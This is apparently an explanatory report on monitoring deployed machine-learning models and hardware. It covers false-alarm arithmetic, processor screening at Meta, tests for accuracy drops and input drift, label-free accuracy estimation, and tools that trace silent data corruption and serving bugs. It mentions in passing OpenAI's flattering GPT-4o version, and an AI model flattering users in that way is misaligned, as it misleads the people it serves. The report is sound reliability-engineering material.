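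The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. Cho and colleagues examined 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. Many of the others came from a rewording that changed the meaning, or from software that failed to recognise that two answers were equivalent. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) attributes such false alarms to the ambiguity of language and calls them hard to avoid.

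Cho and colleagues also had labels for the original questions, so they could count the errors that the relations missed:

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

By these labels, about 37% of the original answers were wrong, and the relation held for almost three quarters of those wrong answers. The true error rate was probably lower, because some questions had several right answers and the labels listed only one. When the original answer was right but the relation broke, the model had often made a mistake on the reworded question, which testing only the original question would not have found. Metamorphic tests can therefore add to labelled tests, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a question still passes them.

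### How many alarms are real

Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms if wrong decisions are rare. Suppose the bank's model makes 100,000 decisions and 0.5% of them, or 500, are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong decisions and also flags 1% of the right ones. It raises 450 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

450 / (450 + 995) ≈ 31%

If 10% of the decisions were wrong, the same check would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms in a published test therefore doesn't apply to a more accurate model. Cho and colleagues' models were often wrong, and the television footage in Kang and colleagues' study came from recordings already known to cause problems.

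Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more errors. If the check caught every wrong decision but still flagged 1% of the right ones, 33% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% of wrong decisions but flagged only 0.1% of the right ones, 82% of its alarms would be correct. The weight-consistency rule raises no false alarms when its precondition holds, however rare faults are, because correct copies never differ.

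A check whose alarms are correct 31% of the time can still be worth using if someone reviews the flagged cases. A loan officer who reviewed all 1,445 flagged applications would see 450 wrong decisions, compared with about seven in a random sample of the same size, but would still have to recognise them as wrong. The check would miss the other 50 wrong decisions.

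## Can a fall in accuracy be detected when few or no right answers are known?

An operator can look for a fall in a model's accuracy over many decisions without knowing which decisions are wrong. The most direct way is to test the model regularly on questions with known answers. Companies with large server fleets already test their processors this way, but a healthy processor passes every test, while even a good model gets some questions wrong.

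### How Meta screens its processors

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes two tools that Meta uses to find defective processors. Both run calculations on chosen inputs and compare the results with known correct ones.

Fleetscanner runs tests that take minutes on servers that are out of service for upgrades or repairs. Ripple runs beside live work in bursts of less than a second, so it doesn't have to wait for maintenance. In 2022 Fleetscanner took five to six months to cover nearly the whole fleet. By 2025, according to Meta, it took 45 to 60 days, and Ripple took only days.

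Dixit and colleagues compared the tools on one family of processor defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detected defects that the tool found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both tools found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Some defects appear only when a processor switches often between test instructions and ordinary work, so Fleetscanner's long, uninterrupted tests miss them. The percentages exclude any defects that neither tool found.

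One wrong result shows that a processor is defective, but a correct result is only weak evidence that it works. A processor might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but 3 by 4 incorrectly, or fail only at a certain voltage or temperature. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on one device every day, and the calculation first failed after six months. Google's defective processors had a median error rate of about one per 1,200 hours of testing. If errors occur at random, a full day of tests would expose a processor with that error rate only about 2% of the time.

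A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores with an unusual pattern of exceptions (errors that interrupt a program). It analyses the exceptions that applications raise during normal work and runs no tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%, but does not say what the 41% measures.

### Test prompts and canary releases

Operators of models have similar options. They can run a benchmark on a schedule, or mix test prompts with live requests, as Ripple does with its calculations. In a canary release, they first give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with those of the old version. Both versions run at the same time, so a change in what users ask affects both. (Miners once took canaries underground to warn them of gas.)

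Repeatedly sending a model the same prompt can be a cheap way to detect that it has changed. In the 2025 study *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent hourly requests to 189 public language-model services from ten providers for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for a single token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

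Customers who can't see the probabilities can compare samples of text from different dates, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes. These tests depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual prompts and send them to the original model.

If a processor's result changes, the processor is faulty, but a model's answers may change without becoming less accurate. The operator needs questions with known answers, often many of them, to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

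### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The operator tests the old and new versions on separate random sets of questions. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect the fall 80% of the time. The number of labelled questions needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

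where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here n is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03², or about 2,900.

Detecting a smaller fall takes far more questions, because n grows with the inverse square of the difference. A fault that spoils one answer in 200 would lower an accuracy of 80% by only 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that fall would take about 160,000 labelled questions for each version. By contrast, a processor that returned one wrong result in 200 on a calculation with a known answer would probably fail within the first thousand attempts.

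Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but then the test needs even more questions.

### Giving both versions the same questions

The operator can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same questions. The comparison then depends only on the questions that exactly one version gets right, because questions that are easy or hard for both don't help to show which version is better.

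Suppose both versions answer 870 questions. The old version alone is right on 57 of them, and the new version alone on 30. If the versions were equally good, each of these 87 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and 57 or more would favour the old version only about 0.3% of the time. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply the test to language models. Their analysis implies that the number of questions needed is roughly

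n = 7.85 × f / d²

with the same error rates as before, where d is the fall in accuracy and f is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. If f is 10%, detecting a fall of 3 points takes about 870 questions instead of 2,900 per version. If f is 2%, detecting a fall of 0.4 points takes about 9,800 instead of 160,000.

Kübler and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally answered 42.4% correctly:

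| Change | Questions whose score changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same setup run again) | 1.3% | +0.02 | No |
| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 | No |
| 8-bit version of the model (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | No |
| 8-bit key-value cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Yes |

The number of changed scores is a poor measure of harm, because the two 8-bit changes altered almost the same number of scores but only one made the model worse.

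Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a fall of only 0.3 points, in a larger model tested on about 20,000 questions. The evidence is fairly weak. Their three tests gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and because they applied these tests to 17 variants, some values just below 5% could occur by chance.

A much larger fall in accuracy, from 57% to 18%, exposed a bug when the larger model ran with 4-bit weights in the serving framework vLLM. The same weights did much better in the Transformers library, so the fault was probably in vLLM, not in the weights.

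Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening such tests by dropping questions whose score rarely changes. They ran one benchmark ten times with some randomness and removed the questions that were always right or always wrong. This almost halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose scores changed in two later comparisons. The method suits changes that slightly alter every answer, such as 4-bit weights. It is less suitable for a bug that affects requests at random, because it removes the questions the model otherwise always gets right, and a failure on one of those is especially strong evidence of a bug.

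The operator can make the same comparison on live traffic by sending each request to both versions and delivering only the old version's answer. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, whenever the two versions differ, exactly one is right. In the example with 870 questions, the bank would need the right answers for only 87.

### Testing for drift in live inputs

Comparing a model with an old version helps only if the model has changed. Accuracy can also fall when the model stays the same, for example because a bank starts to attract different customers. A change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, is called drift. The bank can check for drift in the inputs immediately, because this doesn't require knowing who repays.

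The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare old and new inputs. For every value, it compares the share of old inputs below that value with the share of new inputs below it, and takes the largest difference. Suppose 30% of past applicants earned less than 30 thousand a year, but 45% of this month's applicants do, and this 15-point difference is the largest at any income. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new applications, any difference above about 6 points is significant at the 5% level, so the test detects the change. With 100 of each, the threshold is about 19 points, so the test misses it.

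The test would quickly detect the monthly-income mistake, because nearly all incomes would suddenly fall below the old range, but it would miss the toy loan model's error about student debt because that error was there from the start.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of applying such tests to images, which consist of thousands of numbers. They altered pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one category. The best method ran the pictures through an ordinary classifier and tested whether the classifier's probabilities had changed. It detected 19% of the alterations with 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

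But drift in the inputs doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The drift test easily detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the second set. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right, which did no harm.

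Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues write in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that engineers still rely on drift measurements as a substitute for accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated.

Meta uses a similar comparison to look for hardware faults. It records the typical range of outputs for each neuron (a unit of the network that produces one number) and checks for outputs outside that range while the model runs. This takes a lot of computing resources, so Meta suggests checking only a sample of requests. An alarm might also come from a change in what users ask. A reference execution would show whether that or a hardware fault was the cause.

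### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

Some methods try to estimate the accuracy itself without labels. Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. If the probabilities were reliable, the average confidence would equal the accuracy, but the probabilities often become unreliable when the inputs change.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 labelled test examples right. They choose the threshold, say 0.7, so that 800 of the examples have a confidence above it. These don't have to be the 800 the model got right. If only 720 of 1,000 new inputs have a confidence above 0.7, they estimate an accuracy of 72%.

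Another method trains two models on the same data with different random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. It underestimates the error rate when the models make the same mistakes, as different models often do.

Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy on several image collections. The table shows the estimates' average error in percentage points, after a standard correction to the models' probabilities. In these results, their threshold method uses the entropy of the probabilities instead of the highest probability.

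| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Living-17, animal types seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, animal types not seen in training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, object types not seen in training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

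The threshold method was the most accurate in every row, but it was off by 11 to 18 points on new types of animals or objects, such as breeds of dog missing from the training images. A monitor with errors this large could easily miss a serious fall in accuracy.

### Why no method works in every case

No improvement to these methods can make them reliable for every kind of change. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have small debts and half have large debts. The model approves everyone with small debts and refuses everyone with large ones. The table shows two possible worlds:

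| | Share of applicants | Model's decision | Repay in world A | Repay in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small debts | 50% | Approve | 90% | 60% |
| Large debts | 50% | Refuse | 20% | 40% |

In world A, the model is correct for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, so its accuracy is 85%. In world B, it is correct for 60% of each group, so its accuracy is 60%. The change from A to B might come from a rise in interest rates or a wave of layoffs, neither of which appears on the application form.

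The applications are the same in both worlds, and so are the model's scores, confidence and decisions. A monitor that uses only this information is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of months in world A, it detects the fall in world B in only 1% of months. More applications or a second model's outputs wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

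Garg and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption that fixes how those inputs relate to their right answers. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old inputs and labels and of the new inputs. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed, whether or not its developers state it.

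### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

A common assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each right answer for a given input does not. The new inputs must also resemble ones the operator has already seen. Suppose world A was accurate last year, and the share of applicants with large debts has since risen from 50% to 60%. If people with the same debts still repay as often as before, the model's accuracy is now 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%.

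Another common assumption, called label shift, is that each right answer becomes more or less common, but the inputs that go with it look the same as before. In the example, more people now default, but defaulters have the same mix of debts as before, and so do people who repay. For 60% of applicants to have large debts, the share who repay must have fallen from 55% to about 41%. The model is still right about 81.8% of the people who repay and 88.9% of those who default, so its accuracy is now 0.409 × 0.818 + 0.591 × 0.889 = 86%.

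The same applications therefore imply a one-point fall in accuracy under covariate shift but a one-point rise under label shift, and the bank can't tell from the applications alone which is correct. World B satisfies neither assumption.

Faults in the data can also break these assumptions. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave. But if a database error records active customers as having listened to nothing, their low listening figures no longer mean that they are likely to leave.

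Leest and colleagues compared two methods. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that the data changed but the outcomes did not. It matches each new record with an old one and uses the old label. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many departing customers the model finds with how many of its predicted departures are correct:

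| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More customers who listen little | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the customers wrongly recorded as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well under the change it assumes, but did worse than no method under the other change. When both changes occurred together, the old score was a better estimate than either method's.

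Leest and colleagues' method copies the known data faults into old labelled records, then reweights those records to match the new customers. When data were missing, it estimated the streaming model's accuracy to within 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and supplied the method with a description of them.

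In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers who left almost doubled. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. In week six, a database error affected many records but hardly reduced performance.

### Detecting a fall without estimating its size

It is easier to raise an alarm when accuracy falls than to estimate accuracy precisely. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M, which is designed to ignore changes in the inputs that do not reduce accuracy. During training, D3M learns a range of final layers for the network that fit the training data. For each batch of new inputs, it tries many variants of the network with final layers from this range, and records the largest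 share of answers on which any variant differs from the main model. It raises an alarm if this share is higher than in 90% of normal batches. The variants are expected to disagree most on the kinds of inputs for which training left the answer uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on changes known to reduce accuracy. The table compares its detection rates with those of the drift test on classifier outputs that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' study:

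| Change | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Drift test | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Drift test | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Drift test | 13% | 22% | 46% |

Detectron, an older monitor based on disagreement, detected the change more often than D3M in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models while monitoring. On 50 heart patients, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones also did better than D3M, detecting the change 98% of the time. D3M's results for heart patients varied a lot between runs.

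Nguyen and colleagues then used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years. D3M raised few false alarms, while the drift tests raised more. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, its performance clearly dropped, and all the monitors detected the drop.

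In the tests where accuracy fell, the inputs had also changed, so the monitors had a change to detect. They would not have had one if the bank had moved from world A to world B.

*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes training a second model on earlier labelled datasets to predict accuracy from measurements of how much the data have shifted. This relies on new changes resembling old ones. When Garg and colleagues fitted an older method to known changes in this way, its average error on unfamiliar types of animals fell from 24 to 13 points. Their threshold method still did better, with an average error of 10 points without any fitting.

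### Labels that arrive late

The bank can detect the change from world A to world B only if it learns whether some of its new customers repay. Many labels arrive eventually. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed payment, and that loan defaults take months to appear. In their streaming example, labels arrived after 37 days, so the service could have used a failing model for more than five weeks before it had any evidence of the failure.

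The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. A recent loan has a known outcome only if the borrower has already defaulted or repaid early. Leest and colleagues therefore left the newest loans out of their tests. A bank that calculated accuracy from every loan settled so far would mix typical older loans with unusual recent ones.

The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records can show which approvals were wrong but not which refusals were. To find out, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would lose money on those who default.

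### Audits by people and by other models

For many tasks, people can judge a sample of answers soon after the model gives them. A random sample requires no assumption about what has changed, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model's accuracy is 80%, an audit of 180 answers has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If a model gets only 0.5% of its decisions wrong, a sample of that size has a 41% chance of containing no errors (0.995¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.41).

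Reviewers can find more errors if they look only at decisions that another check has flagged. Their reviews then show how many of the flags are correct, but not how many errors the check missed. In the earlier example of 100,000 loan decisions, the check flagged 1,445 and missed 50 wrong ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged decisions would contain, on average, only about 0.5 of those errors.

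A small human audit can also measure how well a language model grades answers. For *CrossHallu* (2026), a reviewer graded 180 answers without seeing GPT-4o's grades. The reviewer and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 95.0%). In *Shared Doubt* (2026), an automatic grader agreed with people on 90.3% of answers in six languages, but agreement was clearly lower in Japanese. An operator who checked the grader only in English could have missed this.

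Grading errors also make a fall in accuracy harder to detect. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and one with 77% accuracy scores 71.6%. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and the number of answers needed to detect it rises from about 2,900 to about 5,400 per version.

Human labels can be wrong too. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where models disagreed with existing human labels about whether a text contained invented claims. In one collection, the reviewers decided that the text did contain invented claims in 83% of the disputed cases. With the revised labels, the measured accuracy of two models rose by 4.3 and 8.5 points in that collection, and by 2.3 and 3.8 points in a second. The reviewers did not recheck cases where both models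 agreed with the original label, so any mistakes shared by the label and both models remained.

A change of several points can therefore come from new labels alone. To compare a model's accuracy over time, the operator should have the same people grade old and new answers by the same rules, in mixed order and without knowing which is which.

### Reports from users

Complaints can reveal a small fall in accuracy because users see so many answers. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and normally receives 100 complaints. If complaints are independent, the daily number would usually vary by about 10 by chance. If a bug spoils 0.8% of answers and users report one in ten of the bad ones, it adds 80 complaints a day, far more than chance would explain. Detecting the same bug with a benchmark could take tens of thousands of labelled questions.

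Real complaints vary more than this, because users also react to outages, price changes and each other's posts. As with the missed sepsis cases, complaints can't reveal errors that users don't recognise. For example, an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may assume the decision was correct.

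## How is the cause found once outputs look wrong?

A rise in complaints or a fall in a benchmark score shows that something is wrong, but not whether the chip, the software or the model caused it. Finding the cause can be slow. Wen and colleagues cite a training platform where engineers took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose an escalated failure.

Engineers diagnose hardware and implementation faults by looking for the first point where a computation departs from a correct one. A model error has no such point, so they must look for its cause in other ways.

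### From missing database rows to one core

The missing database rows that Meta reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) came from a data-processing job that ran on many machines and computed the size of some non-empty files as zero. The engineers first narrowed the problem down to one machine. It ran many threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, which made the failure hard to study, so they switched to a single thread. They could then link the error to core 59 and to particular numbers. The core computed the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but it correctly computed the integer part of 1.1⁵² as 142.

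The program was still too long for the engineers to tell which instructions failed, so they reduced it from about 430,000 lines of assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions, to 60 lines that reproduced the error.

Engineers can easily repeat such a short test on other cores and machines. If it fails on one core and passes everywhere else, the operator can stop using that core or replace the processor. The job also has to run again on a healthy machine to recover the missing rows.

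Meta says debugging a case like this can take months. In 2025 it still said that tracing corruption to a specific device required extensive engineering and costly telemetry (measurements that machines send back while they run).

### Finding a faulty GPU during training

Core 59 failed on a calculation that the engineers could write down, but faulty GPUs often fail only intermittently. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss went wrong in only one run. At that rate, an engineer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault again (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

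AEGIS, a monitoring system at ByteDance, avoids much of the search for the cause by checking the calculations on each GPU during training. When it confirms an error, it reports the GPU and the operation. The operator then removes the GPU and restarts training from the last saved copy of the model.

Of the 18 incidents AEGIS found, only three had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. It found 12 by comparing activations from the forward pass with the same activations recomputed for the backward pass. It found the other six through checksums and related warnings.

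One of the checksums covers attention, including the softmax step that ATTNChecker leaves out. Suppose two tokens have the attention weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and they receive gradients of 5 and 10 in the backward pass. The gradients for the two values are then 0.7 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.5 and 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.5. These add up to 15, the same as 5 + 10, because each token's weights add up to 1. If a fault changes the 0.6 to 0.9, the total becomes 18 and the check fails.

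In one case, Lei and colleagues traced a fault to a single part of a chip. They compared the faulty GPU's 768-by-2,048 output matrix with the correct one and found that the errors formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbouring entries. They then added an instruction that recorded which execution unit had computed each wrong entry, and it was always unit 94. The same inputs gave correct results on that unit's ordinary arithmetic circuits, so the defect had to be in its matrix circuits.

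Like SpareTrain, AEGIS repeats calculations on the same GPU, so it can miss a permanent defect that produces the same error each time. But in all the incidents Lei and colleagues observed, the errors came and went even when the program stayed the same. This suggests that repeating calculations on the same GPU is more useful than the example of a permanently defective multiplier implies, although AEGIS would have been less likely to find perfectly repeatable defects in the first place.

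A mismatch can come from a software bug rather than faulty hardware. One alarm came from a bug in the training framework, which read invalid data and wrote outside the memory reserved for it. Replacing the GPU would not have fixed that bug.

### When only the training job looks wrong

Engineers sometimes see a strange loss curve or a crash without an alarm from any particular GPU. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same saved model on the same machines. The loss spiked in six runs, but not always at the same step. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

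A crash can also point to the wrong place. In another case, a GPU corrupted a calculation that assigned tokens to parts of the model. The program crashed several lines later, in correct code where the sizes of two arrays no longer matched.

Recording every intermediate result would show where the first error occurred, but Zheng and colleagues found that checking the output of every operation made a run take almost eight times as long. Heavy recording can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, it reduced the error rate, apparently because it changed how the calculations ran.

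ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, starts with a coarse comparison. It divides the machines into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. ByteDance fixes the order of all operations in advance, so healthy machines produce identical fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ, SDCHunter can run a third copy on spare machines to determine which half is wrong. The operator removes the suspect group and can resume training within an hour.

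SDCHunter then repeats the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one. This time it compares all the intermediate results, finds the first that differs, and looks up which GPU computed it. If every copy were corrupted in the same way, the comparison would find nothing, and the engineers would have to rerun the step on machines they already knew to be healthy.

At ByteDance, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with certain operations and numbers. SDCHunter repeats the exact work that went wrong. It had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper. In tests with artificial faults, it detected 91% of them.

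### Comparing two implementations step by step

Developers can use the same method to find a bug in serving software. They run the same prompt through a trusted implementation, compare the intermediate results, and look for the first real difference. In a survey by Gu and colleagues, developers did this by hand in about half of the resolved cases. EKKA, a diagnosis system from the same researchers, automates the process.

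This comparison is harder than one between two GPUs because the programs are organised differently. For example, vLLM computes queries, keys and values in one component, while Hugging Face Transformers uses three. Components with the same name can also do different things. Both programs have a RotaryEmbedding component, which handles token positions, but in Transformers it calculates a set of rotations and in vLLM it applies them. EKKA uses a language model to work out which parts correspond.

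Next, the language model writes code that puts the activations into the same form. If Transformers produces lists of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers for each token, the code joins them into one list of 2,048, to match vLLM's. EKKA checks that the results have the same shape and prompts the model for a correction if they don't.

The two programs also round differently, so EKKA compares the serving framework's error with the reference's own rounding error:

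R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the serving framework's output, X_R is the reference's output in the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output in full precision. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a component's full-precision output is (3.006, 4.008). In bfloat16, the reference rounds this to (3, 4). The difference is (0.006, 0.008), which has a length of 0.01. The table shows the ratio for three possible outputs from the serving framework:

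| Serving framework's output | Distance from full precision | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| (3.0156, 4), where one number rounds the other way | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| (3, 4.5), caused by a bug | 0.492 | 49 |

EKKA treats a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. Gu and colleagues measured ratios below 1.41 for at least 99% of correct components, and ratios from 3.1 to 1,094 for the components with known bugs.

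EKKA flags the first component from which the ratio stays high as the suspected cause. It ignores an isolated high ratio, because that may come from a mistake in the code that lines up the activations. If successive components have ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 4.0, 1.0, 6.2, 5.8 and 7.1, it ignores the 4.0 and flags the component with 6.2. The later components may be correct but have received wrong inputs.

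Gu and colleagues tested EKKA on 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang. Each attempt could name up to three suspected components. EKKA identified the faulty component in 80% of first attempts and found it within five attempts for 88% of the bugs. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Two general coding agents using the same language model did worse, although they had the bug report and a script that reproduced the problem.

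Much of the difficulty was in lining up the activations. In a test on nine of the bugs, EKKA's first-attempt accuracy fell from 84% to 39% without its tools and worked examples for this step.

EKKA also diagnosed four unresolved bugs, and the frameworks' developers confirmed all four. In one, SGLang produced images with garbled text because it rescaled the image model's predictions by their standard deviation instead of their length. Another of the four is also among the 17 test bugs.

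The test probably overstates how well EKKA would do on bugs in general. Gu and colleagues left out 24 of 36 surveyed bugs in the parts of the software that EKKA examines. Some needed hardware they did not have, and others appeared only with particular timing or text lengths. They also say that EKKA is less suitable for scheduling bugs and hardware corruption, because these may not produce the same difference each time. Claude's compiler bug would be difficult to diagnose with EKKA for the same reason, since it depended on what else the server was processing.

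### When the reference has the same bug

If both programs contain the same bug, the comparison can't find it. Suppose the correct output in the earlier example is (3.006, 4.508), but a bug in both programs reduces the second number by 0.5. The reference then produces (3.006, 4.008) in full precision and (3, 4) in bfloat16. The serving framework also produces (3, 4), so the error ratio is 1.

Developers then need another source for the right result, such as the model's written specification or an implementation by a different team. If both programs score well below the model developer's published benchmark score, they may share a bug, although the developer may also have used different prompts or settings.

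The comparison must also start before the input reaches the model. To find the monthly-income mistake or Claude Code's deletion bug, engineers would have to compare the original form or conversation with what the model received.

### Why a model error has no first wrong step

When the model refuses the applicant with the student loan, repeating the calculation on a healthy machine or with an independent program would give the same result at every step. The model receives only the amount of debt, so another applicant with the same income and 10 thousand of credit-card debt gets the same score, whatever the weights are. If the applicant with the student loan would repay and the other would default, no set of weights can give the right decision for both. An engineer might blame the debt weight, because lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 would correct the first decision, but part of the problem is that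 the application form doesn't record the kind of debt.

Comparing a model with an older version doesn't usually reveal a single wrong step either. Training generally changes weights throughout a network, so if OpenAI ran the flattering version of GPT-4o beside its predecessor, the two models' intermediate results would probably differ from the first layers onward, in good answers as well as bad ones.

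### Looking for a pattern in the errors

Developers can instead look for groups of inputs where errors are common. Suppose the bank experimentally approves 400 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have refused, and 120 of them repay. It then sorts them by their main debt:

| Main debt | Applicants | Repaid | Share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student loan | 80 | 60 | 75% |
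| Credit card | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Car loan | 120 | 24 | 20% |

People with student loans are a fifth of these applicants but account for half of the wrong refusals. The bank can find this pattern only if it has recorded the type of debt. It should also confirm the pattern on new applicants, because some groupings will look significant by chance if it tries many.

The pattern also doesn't prove that the type of debt is the cause. People with student loans may be younger, or more likely to get a pay rise. This may not matter for predicting repayment, but it could if the bank uses the result to decide what other information to collect.

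### Removing parts of the input or prompt

Developers can also change one part of an input and see whether the answer changes. If the bank removes the applicant's debts from the input, the logit rises from −0.5 to 2.5 and the model approves the loan. This shows that the debts led to the refusal, but not that the refusal was wrong, since the same change would reverse the decision for someone who would default.

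The method works best when developers can measure whether each change improves the answers, as Anthropic could when it looked for the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt.

Testing a long prompt by removing one line at a time requires many comparisons, so some harmless lines may appear to matter by chance. The method can also miss lines that have the same effect. If two lines both contain an instruction to be brief, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies. Removing lines in pairs could reveal this, but testing every pair in a 40-line prompt would take 780 comparisons.

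### Tracing an error to the training data

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused an error is to train the model again without it. Doing this for every example in a large collection takes far too much computation, so researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect instead. If learning from an example would move the weights in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, that example may have caused the error.

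Often no single example is responsible. Deleting one of the bank's old records would barely change the debt weight, because thousands of others support it. A search for the most influential record might find an unusual borrower and miss the general pattern.

The cause may also be how developers chose the labels. Removing any one patient from the first Epic Sepsis Model's training data would not have changed its definition of sepsis. Similarly, OpenAI could test whether ratings based on users' clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery by retraining the model without those ratings, but this would not identify a single faulty example.

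### Inspecting a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to try to find out how it reaches its answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain its models completely, which has proved difficult. The team now puts more effort into safety problems, including the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations of recent incidents often depended on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced the decision. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

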